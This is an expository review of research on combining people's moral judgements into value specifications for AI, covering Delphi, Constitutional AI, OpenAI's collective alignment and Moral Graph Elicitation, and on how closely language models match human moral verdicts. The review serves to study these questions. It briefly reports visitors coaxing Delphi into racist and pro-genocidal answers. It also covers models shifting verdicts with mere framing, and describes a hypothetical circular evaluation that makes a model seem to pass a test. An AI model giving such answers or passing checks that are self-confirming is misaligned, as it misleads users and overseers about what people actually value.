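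Preserving the distribution represents the minority's view in proportion to its support. This works well for a system that describes opinion, since people deserve to know that the group is split three to two. It is much harder to defend for a system that allocates organs, because two patients with identical records could get different treatment by chance.

Bargaining leaves the penalty at 7 because lowering it would be worse for two people and raising it would be worse for the other three. If they could also negotiate about other matters, the first two might accept a penalty of 2 in return for closer checks on whether patients start drinking again. Bargaining therefore lets people gain on the issues they care about most. But the result depends heavily on what happens if they fail to agree. If the current penalty had been 1, the same five people with the same opinions would have kept it at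 1.

The best method depends on why the judgements count, so a hospital has to decide that before choosing one. If the judgements are evidence of what is right, there is a case for averaging them, because independent errors partly cancel out. But the three who reject any penalty may do so on principle, in which case the five answers are not imprecise measurements of the same thing. If the judgements count because people have a right to a say in the rules, voting or bargaining is easier to justify.

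### Experts and affected groups

Specifying human values for AI also requires deciding whose judgements to combine. Experts know more about matters of fact, such as how often former drinkers relapse. Experience may improve their moral judgement too. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose view Greene (2017) discusses, argues that intuition can be flexible and intelligent because it reflects a lifetime of experience. A nurse who has cared for hundreds of transplant patients may notice that a rule is cruel before she can explain why.

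There is some evidence that philosophers reason better than other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, and in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than comparison groups. Yet philosophers were still subject to order effects, and in another study Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite, intelligence analysts were more susceptible than students to the wording of the disease problem. Experts learn best when they find out whether they were right. A surgeon soon learns whether a transplanted liver has failed, but she cannot find out from a test whether she should have given it to someone else.

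People who will live under a rule have a different claim to be heard. They suffer from its mistakes, and they may notice problems that experts miss, as a patient group did with the five-year limit in Britain's liver score. But patients have a personal interest in the result, and a rule that helps one patient can hurt another. In Kurschilgen's experiment, once players knew their roles and real money was at stake, their choices became more selfish than their moral answers. It is also unclear who counts as affected. Future patients can't attend a meeting, and donors' families may object to rules that patients would accept.

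A hospital could reduce the conflict of interest by asking kidney patients to judge the rules for allocating livers. Most of them would know what it is like to wait for an organ, and few would move up the liver list because of their answers. Liver specialists could correct their factual mistakes without voting. The liver patients might reasonably object that other people were deciding for them, so the hospital would still need to let them challenge the rule, and to answer their objections, before using it.

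## How are people's moral judgements turned into guidance for AI systems?

A study of moral judgement may collect hundreds of answers, many of them conflicting, and software can't follow them until someone turns them into a value specification. The transplant studies did this by calculating numerical weights from people's choices. Chatbot researchers have mostly instead trained models on cases that people have labelled, written principles that people have approved, or interviewed people about what matters to them.

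### Learning from labelled examples

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of short written scenarios about justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. In one scenario, labelled "unacceptable", the narrator pushes an elderly man in a wheelchair to the ground. A model that predicts the labels of new scenarios has learned something about which acts people condemn. The language models of 2020 had only partial success at predicting these labels.

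A year later, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) used such labels to train a model, Delphi, rather than to test one. Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, which its developers took from ETHICS and three other collections. Paid online crowdworkers had labelled all four, and the developers kept their labels unchanged. The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), describes these workers as mostly educated, white and American.

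Delphi gives moral judgements of acts described in text. For example, it rates killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, but killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The figure of 1.7 million overstates the number of human judgements used to train Delphi, because the developers often made several training examples from one judgement. If a worker had written that it is kind to protect other people's feelings, the developers also generated the statement that it is rude, and trained Delphi to contradict it.

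Most disagreement between people is lost when their moral judgements are turned into guidance for AI systems. To build Delphi, a model that makes moral judgements, Jiang and colleagues took 21,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. They describe these scenarios as "unambiguous", so the scenarios contain little disagreement to begin with. To test Delphi, they asked three crowdworkers whether each of its answers was plausible, and counted an answer as correct if the majority said yes. By this measure, Delphi was right in 92.8 percent of 1,000 new situations. But if 30 percent of people would find an answer implausible, a panel of three would still approve it 78 percent of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³), and the score would not reveal the objection. In a separate automatic test, the researchers also counted "good" and "up to you" as the same answer, so Delphi was not penalised for confusing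 a good act with a merely permitted one.

According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors to Delphi's website easily got it to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and within days the site added a disclaimer. Jiang and colleagues later tested Delphi more systematically by pairing 38 human rights with 213 groups of people. It denied the right in 1.3 percent of cases, and in 6 percent when the group was defined by wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2 percent. Some of the denials may therefore have described how the world treats poor people rather than how it should treat them, and a verdict of a few words can't resolve that ambiguity.

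Delphi's developers present it as a description of what certain people think. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a model that issues moral judgements creates and reinforces norms, whatever its developers intend. The objection is right about how people would use such a system. Someone who asks Delphi about her plans and reads "it's rude" has been given a moral judgement without being told whose opinion it reflects or how many people disagreed.

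Jiang and colleagues built two successors to Delphi. For Delphi+, they took 78,131 questions that visitors had asked on the website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and had at least three workers check each of Delphi's answers. Adding the results to the training data cut the rate of denials of human rights from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. The other combines Delphi's verdicts with ten written moral rules, such as a rule against killing. It breaks an act into parts, judges each part using both Delphi and the rules, and searches for the judgement that leaves the fewest contradictions. For "mass genocide for greater good", the verdicts against killing override Delphi's favourable verdict on "achieve a greater good". This system did 3.7 percent better on provocative questions from the website and 2.0 percent worse on ordinary ones.

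Both repairs depend on the researchers' own moral views about which answers to correct and which rules to add. Jiang and colleagues accept this, and compare the combination of rules and cases to Rawls's reflective equilibrium. One successor to ETHICS, *EALM* (2023), rewrote it as questions and answers, a format closer to conversation.

Labelled examples use the basic method of dilemma studies, but they don't record the reasons for a verdict, and taking a majority vote also discards how many people disagreed. Delphi's scores don't show whether the same workers would give the same labels a week later, so the noise ceiling (the highest score that inconsistent labelling would allow) is unknown for its score of 92.8 percent.

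### Writing principles with the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI, which uses a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against the principles and revises it, and Anthropic trains the model on the revisions. A model then compares further answers by the same principles, and these comparisons guide a second round of training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that many of the principles draw on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and argues that the public can understand and debate the principles more easily than the choices of crowdworkers.

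Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested whether the public could write the constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because such participants had given poor data in a pilot. This made the sample less representative of the public, since only 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023.

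Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements of their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, such as that the AI should be as helpful as possible. Participants contributed another 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, along with requests that training on a constitution could not satisfy, such as asking the AI to report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.

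To choose among them, the researchers sorted participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and found two. They then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

Suppose one group has 650 members and the other 350. If everyone in the first group and 65 percent of the second agree with a statement, 88 percent of participants support it, but it scores only 0.65. If 86 percent of each group agree with another statement, it scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution, although the first has more support overall.

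*Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that the collective process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring keeps the larger of the two groups from outvoting the smaller, but it does not protect minorities within each group. If people with a disability make up 5 percent of each group, a principle that every one of them rejects can still score 0.90. The researchers chose the cut-off to get 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, so that the existing training method would be likely to work.

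Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The public model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, and it tended to reframe contentious topics positively where the other refused to answer. These results show that public principles can produce a usable model, but the study did not directly measure whether the model follows them. *C3AI* (2025) observed that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

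The process resembles a moral questionnaire and has the same main defect, which is that participants never had to choose between two principles they liked. The experiment also doesn't show whether a different thousand Americans would have approved the same list.

### Asking the public to correct a draft

OpenAI started with its existing Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants did not read the Spec. Each looked at 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each request and explained the ranking.

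OpenAI compared these rankings with the Spec by having a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent agreement rate is hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of responses, random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the document.

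OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one method, a reasoning model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported those changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

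OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some for the next version of the Spec, postponed others, and rejected others for reasons of principle or practicality. One reason for caution was that some effects can't be seen in a single conversation. A participant may reasonably like a persuasive political message without considering what would happen if a chatbot wrote millions of them. Similarly, participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety.

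Ranking responses is a kind of choice experiment. A conjoint experiment would vary the responses' attributes at random, but OpenAI did not, so the rankings can't show whether people disliked a response for its opinion, its tone or its length. The written explanations partly make up for this. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals expressed what they meant, and the published agreement figure doesn't measure whether people would rank the responses the same way again.

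### Interviewing people about what matters to them

When people vote on statements, they can agree on ones that say little. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that the public constitution exercise produced comments such as "The AI should be fun", which different people could support for different reasons. They also consider the scenarios in ETHICS too simple to help with the ambiguous questions people actually ask. Their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, defines a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, because attending to them is part of living well. For someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, the opening hours are only a practical matter, but attention to whether the place allows an intimate conversation may reflect a value.

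They tried the method on 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. It has five steps.

1. The participant picks one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One is from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and one about the weapons used by the rioters at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.
2. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks what the answer should take into account. If the participant replies with a slogan, it asks what good the slogan protects, or for a story about a choice the participant made.
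3. The chatbot summarises the result on a "values card", which the participant can correct. If an earlier card seems to express the same value, the program offers that one instead.
4. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser.
5. When most participants agree that one value is wiser than another in a given context, the program draws an arrow between them. The resulting network is the moral graph.

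Developers could then use PageRank, a method invented for ranking web pages, to find the highest-ranked value in each context. If one participant judges value A wiser than value B, and another judges value D wiser than A, the first judgement also raises D's score. Counting the votes for each value separately would lose that information.

The 500 interviews took a median of 15 minutes per person and produced a graph with 85 values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues assess the graph by six criteria that they think any such target for AI training should meet.

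| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | Clear guidance in particular situations | A sample conversation in which the cards guided each reply |
| Generalisable | Guidance for new situations | Participants chose cards from other questions as often as cards from their own (38% each) |
| Scalable | Wiser values as more people take part | One value rose in the ranking as participants joined |
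| Robust | Resistance to outside influence | People who began with slogans felt as well represented as others |
| Legitimate | Endorsement by the people affected | 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position |
| Auditable | Values that people can inspect and trace | Each card leads back to participants' answers |

The evidence is strongest for legitimacy. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis exercises with 300 people each, and participants rated the interviews higher than the Polis exercises on every relevant question. The evidence for the other criteria is weaker. Women who had considered an abortion expressed the rising value, "Informed Autonomy", more often than any other, but this is a single example, and only 22 percent of their 60 conversations produced it. The equal rates of 38 percent may show that values transfer to new situations. They may instead show that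 the cards are general enough to suit almost any situation, which would be evidence that the cards are not fine-grained.

One published interview shows how the method can leave out part of a person's view. A Christian woman first said that abortion is murder. After several questions, the chatbot gave her a card saying that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in a false religion would violate her own faith. The chatbot assured her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, and she accepted it "only with fellow Christians". The card omitted both that condition and her judgement that abortion is wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues aim to find the values behind slogans, but this participant's value included both the judgement and the condition.

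The language model also has a lot of influence, because it conducts the interview, writes the card and composes stories designed to make a change of values look like a gain in wisdom. Participants who agree may be responding to a well-told story, a risk that Klingefjord and colleagues recognise. Each person's card comes from one interview, so the trial doesn't show whether a second interview, or a different model, would produce the same card. This needs testing, because an older interview about moral reasoning had poor retest reliability. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph.

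### Specifying how people would reach agreement

A specification could also describe how people settle their differences, and leave an AI system to work out the answer in each case. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from contractualism, the view that people who value different things should follow the terms they would agree to under fair conditions. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate. Since this is rarely possible, they propose that an AI system use less demanding substitutes, such as simulating the negotiation or following a rule that reflects earlier agreements, and choose among them according to the stakes and the resources each requires.

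One way to measure the quality of an agreement is to multiply together each person's gain compared with having no agreement. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., and a host wants to hold a New Year's Eve party and invites both neighbours. If the party ends at 1 a.m., the host gains 6 and each neighbour gains 2, so the product is 6 × 2 × 2 = 24. If it ends at midnight, the host gains 4 and each neighbour gains 3, so the product is 4 × 3 × 3 = 36. The total gain is 10 either way, but the product is higher for the midnight ending because the gains are more equal.

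The system should then choose the method with the highest expected value of

product of the gains − cost of using the method

Applying the 10 p.m. rule takes almost no effort but gains nothing. If simulating the negotiation would lead to the midnight party, it is worth doing as long as the effort is less than 36. However, this comparison depends on the units. The simulation isn't worthwhile if the effort is 40, but if we measure everything in units a tenth of the size, the product becomes 36,000 and the effort only 400, so the simulation becomes worthwhile. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as one possible version of their idea, and anyone using it would have to choose a scale first.

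They tested the idea by giving language models 240 decisions that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when the colleague can't be reached. In half of them, breaking a rule would benefit everyone. Models told to follow rules gave short answers and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the most. Those told to choose a method first came in between, and the instruction seemed to help the smallest model most.

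The researchers decided the right answers themselves by working out what a negotiation would produce. The success of simulated negotiation therefore shows that models can carry out the procedure, but not whether the colleague would consent to having the file opened. The approach's cases and theory come from experiments on when people think it acceptable to break a rule. But a simulated agreement contains no new human judgements, and in this test the researchers didn't compare the simulations with the agreements that real people reach.

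### What developers' specifications draw on

Moral psychology has had little visible influence on the specifications that companies publish. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) said that the first draft reflected existing company documents, research and experience in designing model behaviour, and work in progress, a list that names no studies of moral judgement. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a mix of background values and explicit rules that OpenAI revises as it learns from use, and treats collective alignment as a form of public feedback. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that the company had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people. Anthropic still publishes a constitution for Claude, and Levine and colleagues attribute the 2026 version to five named people and the company.

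OpenAI uses the public's judgements to test and correct the Spec, which its staff wrote. Survey results do not directly become rules, and reviewers can consider harms that participants could not see. The company can also ignore any result it dislikes. OpenAI has published the rankings and explanations, so outside researchers could give them to several independent teams and see whether the teams propose the same changes to the Spec.

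## How closely do language models match human moral judgement?

Developers rely on language models to interpret people's moral views. OpenAI had a model rank responses according to its Model Spec, and in Moral Graph Elicitation a chatbot summarised what each participant cared about. If a model misjudges what people think, a specification built with its help will contain the same mistake. Researchers have therefore compared models' moral judgements with people's, using several measures that can give very different results.

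### Agreement, distance and sensitivity

The simplest measure is agreement with the majority, which is the share of cases where the model gives the same answer as most people. It ignores the size of the majority. To take that into account, researchers ask the model the same question many times, because its answers can vary, and calculate

distance = |share of people who accept the act − share of the model's answers that accept it|

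Suppose 60 percent of people think it is acceptable for a woman to miss her sister's wedding for a job interview, and 40 percent do not. Three models might score as follows.

| How often the model answers "acceptable" | Agreement with the majority | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 0.40 |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 0 |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 0.10 |

If 60 percent of people judge an action acceptable, a model that always answers "acceptable" gets a perfect score for agreement with the majority. It does worse than a coin toss when scored by the distance between its distribution of answers and people's, because its answers don't reflect the 40 percent who disagree.

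The right measure depends on the purpose. Always giving the majority answer works best for predicting what one person will say. If people split 60/40 on a question, the majority answer is right 60 percent of the time, while a model that copies the split is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time. People also change their answers from week to week, which limits how accurate these predictions can be. The distance between the model's distribution of answers and the public's is more useful for telling a developer how divided the public is.

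Sensitivity is how much answers change when one detail of a case changes. Suppose 40 percent of people would smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger, and 55 percent would do it for their own child. A model with figures of 10 and 25 percent is 30 points too low in both cases, but it is as sensitive to the family tie as people are, because its figure also rises by 15 points. A model that answers 40 percent in both cases matches people on the stranger but is not sensitive to the family tie.

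### Cases that divide people

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured the distance between model and human verdicts on 1,618 real dilemmas from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset includes 51,776 verdicts from forum members, about 32 for each dilemma. They asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. The average distance ranged from 0.23 for OpenAI's o1 to 0.34 for DBRX Instruct, and pooling all the models' answers reduced it to 0.22.

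These averages are less impressive than they may look. The dataset has nearly equal numbers of dilemmas at every level of consensus, from an even split to unanimity, so the majority's share averages about 75 percent. A model that always gave the majority answer would therefore score about 0.25, as would one that split its answers evenly on every dilemma.

The models came close to human judgements when at least 90 percent of people agreed, but in the most divided dilemmas the distance between OpenAI's models and people rose to about 0.34. In those dilemmas, a model that always gave the majority answer would be at a distance of about 0.45, and one that split its answers evenly would be at about 0.05. The models varied their answers a little, but they often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". People who ask a chatbot for moral advice are more likely to ask about a divided case than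 an obvious one.

The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 groups. The ten most common accounted for 81.6 percent of the models' mentions and 35.2 percent of people's. Autonomy made up 22.3 percent of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5 percent of people's.

The team gave a model a different set of values to reason from each time to widen the range, choosing values according to how often people mention them in dilemmas on that topic. This cut the average distance from 22 points to 8. It fell from 31 points to 5 in the dilemmas where people were most divided, but an even split would achieve the same result there. The overall average is therefore better evidence that the method works. But the researchers took the values from the same dataset, so a test on new dilemmas would be more convincing.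 Russo and colleagues also note that users often receive a single reply, so they may never see the variety.

### Firm answers about kidneys

Models are just as decisive about transplants. Dickerson and colleagues gave models 14 choices between kidney patients, repeating each choice 60 times, and compared the answers with people's. People chose the less popular patient 17.3 percent of the time. Models did so less often, from 0.2 percent of the time for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

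The researchers then let the language models flip a coin instead of choosing. People used this option across the whole range of cases, perhaps for several of the reasons identified in models of human indecision, but the language models hardly used it. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most of the language models.

The models also combined attributes more rigidly than people did. People generally chose a younger patient over one who drank less, but would choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker.

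Further training helped with some of this. The team trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on another ten from each. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58 to 77 percent correct when it had to choose a patient, and from 45 to 66 percent when it could also flip a coin. A decision tree, a much simpler program that learned only from these data, scored 78 and 64 percent.

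After training, the models did flip coins, but mostly not when the person had. More than 60 percent of their coin flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped. These errors are less serious than they seem, because the training examples described the patients but not the person deciding. If a fifth of people flip a coin in a given case, a model that flips equally often has a distance of zero but will miss 80 percent of the individual flips.

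### Changing the case, or only the way someone tells it

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They added a detail that spelled out the benefits, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned strangers into relatives. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

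People's judgements shifted in the same direction as the models'. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, acceptance rose by 12.2 points when strangers became relatives, by 10.5 when the suffering was described vividly, and by 8.3 when the benefits were made explicit. Most models, however, responded most strongly to explicit benefits.

A model that agreed with people about the original cases did not necessarily respond to changes in them as people did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65 percent of the original cases, and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, an older and smaller model, on only 35 percent. But OpenHermes's responses to vivid suffering correlated more strongly with people's, at 0.61 compared with 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. These correlations are based on at most 20 dilemmas, so they are too imprecise to rank the models. For example, a correlation of 0.40 from 20 cases is compatible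 with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.7.

Sauter and Schirmer also raised and lowered the sensitivity of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by adjusting its internal activity, which lowered its scores on tests of other abilities by 1 to 3 points. A developer using this technique would first have to decide how much a family tie should count.

It can be reasonable to change a verdict when the facts change, but usually not when someone just tells the story differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, altered the presentation of 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and recorded how often four models changed their verdicts.

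| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial edits, such as a different location | 7.5% |
| Added remarks that favour or blame the narrator | 10.8% |
| Retelling in neutral first-person or third-person style | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| Giving only the story, with no request for a verdict | 55.0% |

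The trivial edits probably had little effect, since the models' verdicts changed 4 to 13 percent of the time even when they were given the same text again. The other changes had more effect. In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea even though caffeine makes her anxious. At first, three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming him.

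When the models received only the story, the share of replies that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38 to 9 percent. Some of this drop may come from misclassified replies, because two people who sorted such replies into the five possible verdicts agreed only 66 percent of the time. Models that reason at length before answering were not much more consistent, as changes in the instructions altered 19.4 percent of their verdicts.

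Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment shows that an agreement score from one set of instructions may not hold for another. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, go further and conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva can't show that models' judgements are less stable than people's, because they did not show the altered stories to people, who might also judge a man differently when he tells his own story.

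### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can also reach the same judgement as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 items from the ETHICS collection. For three of the collection's five subjects (everyday morality, duties and justice), the people and models also picked their reasons from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88 to 89 percent of items, about as often as the human judges agreed with one another.

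In one item, someone says that he needn't pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All three human judges and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the judges called it irrelevant to the toll, while the models all called it morally wrong. Across the items about duties, people likewise most often classified an excuse as irrelevant (38 percent of the time), while the three leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57 percent).

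The difference could matter in a new case. If the driver had said that he borrowed the car, the excuse would be just as irrelevant, but a system that objected only to the theft might accept it. But models' stated reasons may not be what produced their verdicts, so this possibility still needs to be tested.

The team also compared the moral principles that people and models chose, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. They measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that both chose by the number that either chose. If a person picks harm and honesty and a model picks harm and respect, the overlap is 1/3, or 0.33. For everyday wrongs, the average overlap was 0.35 between a person and a model, 0.42 between two people and 0.69 between two leading models. For duties, it was 0.24 between a person and a model and 0.27 between two people. People differ from one another almost as much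 as they differ from models, so low overlap alone is weak evidence that the models reason differently. The consistent preference for "morally wrong" is stronger evidence, although it is based on only five human judges, all from a broadly Central European background.

### Which models have researchers tested?

| Study | Models compared with people or tested for stability |
|---|---|
| Russo and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, o1, o3-mini, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, Qwen 1.5 72B, DBRX Instruct |
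| Dickerson and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Sauter and Schirmer | 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-8B |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Qwen2.5 72B, and four reasoning models |
| Machidon and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2, and four smaller open models |

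OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest models tested in the five studies. We can't assume that the successors match human moral judgement more closely. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from most companies followed moral rules more firmly than older ones, which would take them further from human judgement on questions where people disagree.

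### Can models replace human participants?

If language models answered as people do, researchers could survey models instead of people at a fraction of the cost. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 464 scenarios from five published papers, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from a car. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. The researchers called this result "just one anecdote" and expected models to supplement human participants rather than replace them.

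A correlation shows whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Suppose people rate four acts at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a model rates them at −4, −2, 2 and 4. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the model's ratings are twice as extreme. Matthew Grizzard's team found a similar pattern when they compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with 940 people. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlations were high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of 60 situations. The models tended to rate good acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

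A high correlation is also easier to get when the acts range from rescue to serious harm. Even in 2023, GPT-3.5 did worse on cases where intuitions conflict. Unlike people, it did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

Later experiments found biases that would mislead a researcher who relied on models. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports using a representative sample of 285 Americans, 22 realistic dilemmas, and the models GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In other moral dilemmas, they had a stronger preference than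 people for doing nothing.

In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", however the question was phrased. If a woman asks whether she should report a colleague, and later asks whether she should keep quiet about him, a model that answers "no" both times has given her contradictory advice. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models still showed both biases in more natural cases, while people showed neither.

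A model can also score highly by remembering published test items and people's answers to them, which may be in the online text it was trained on. *How are those AI participants doing anyway?*, a forum post, explains that Dillion's team checked for this by giving GPT-3.5 the beginning of a scenario and seeing whether it completed the text as in the original. It did not, so they concluded that it had not memorised the scenarios. This check could miss a model that had learned how people judged a scenario but could not recite it.

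Newer studies face the same risk. Russo and colleagues point out that models train extensively on Reddit, including the forum that supplied their dilemmas. They therefore used recent posts, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them, and discarded any that it still identified as coming from the forum, which left only 7.2 percent. The posts were too new for the model to have memorised, so it presumably recognised the kind of story. Machidon and colleagues collected new judgements, but used ETHICS items that had been public since 2020.

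Finally, models represent too narrow a range of views. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) tried to repeat 14 studies with GPT-3.5 in place of people. They could not analyse six because GPT-3.5 gave almost the same answer every time to questions on which people differ. Three of the other eight gave the original result. The kidney and Reddit studies show that newer models still vary much less than people.

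Dillion and colleagues warned that a model "can act as only a single participant", however many times a researcher questions it. If someone counted 1,000 runs as 1,000 people, the usual formula would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but in the wedding example, the model that always answers "acceptable" would still be 40 points from the truth. Models also represent some groups poorly, including people over 65 and the very religious.

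Models can still save researchers work. Dillion and colleagues suggest using them to try out survey questions before giving them to people. Models may also be useful for labelling text. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, asked Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick which moral concerns appeared in news and social media posts. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of human annotators. They missed 19 percent of the moral content, compared with 53 percent for people, but raised somewhat more false alarms. Recognising that a post appeals to loyalty is a different task from deciding how much loyalty should matter, so good labelling does not justify using models' answers to that question in place of the public's.

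### Learning human values from the model that needs them

Using models in place of people is most dangerous when the aim is to specify values for AI. Suppose a company wants its next assistant to reflect public opinion about reporting a dishonest colleague. To save money, it surveys its current model instead of the public. Sixty percent of people approve of reporting the colleague, but the model approves 95 percent of the time. The company writes 95 percent into its specification, trains the new assistant to match, and tests it against the same simulated survey. The assistant matches the survey exactly, so it appears to pass, although its approval rate is 35 points higher than the public's. Repeating the process can't expose the error, because the company never surveys people.

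The current model's answers also depend on the company's earlier decisions. If the company trained it to be cautious, the simulated public will be cautious too. The company could then cite "public opinion" to support a policy it chose itself.

Milder forms of this circularity affect the research on models. Russo and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the dilemmas and filter the results, and they report no human check of the rewritten versions. Sauter and Schirmer used GPT-4o to write their variations, which they reviewed by hand. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash to alter the stories, and two reviewers checked 100 of the altered versions. They also left Gemini 2.5 Flash out of the models they tested in case it favoured its own writing. Human checks limit the problem but may not catch a subtle change of emphasis.

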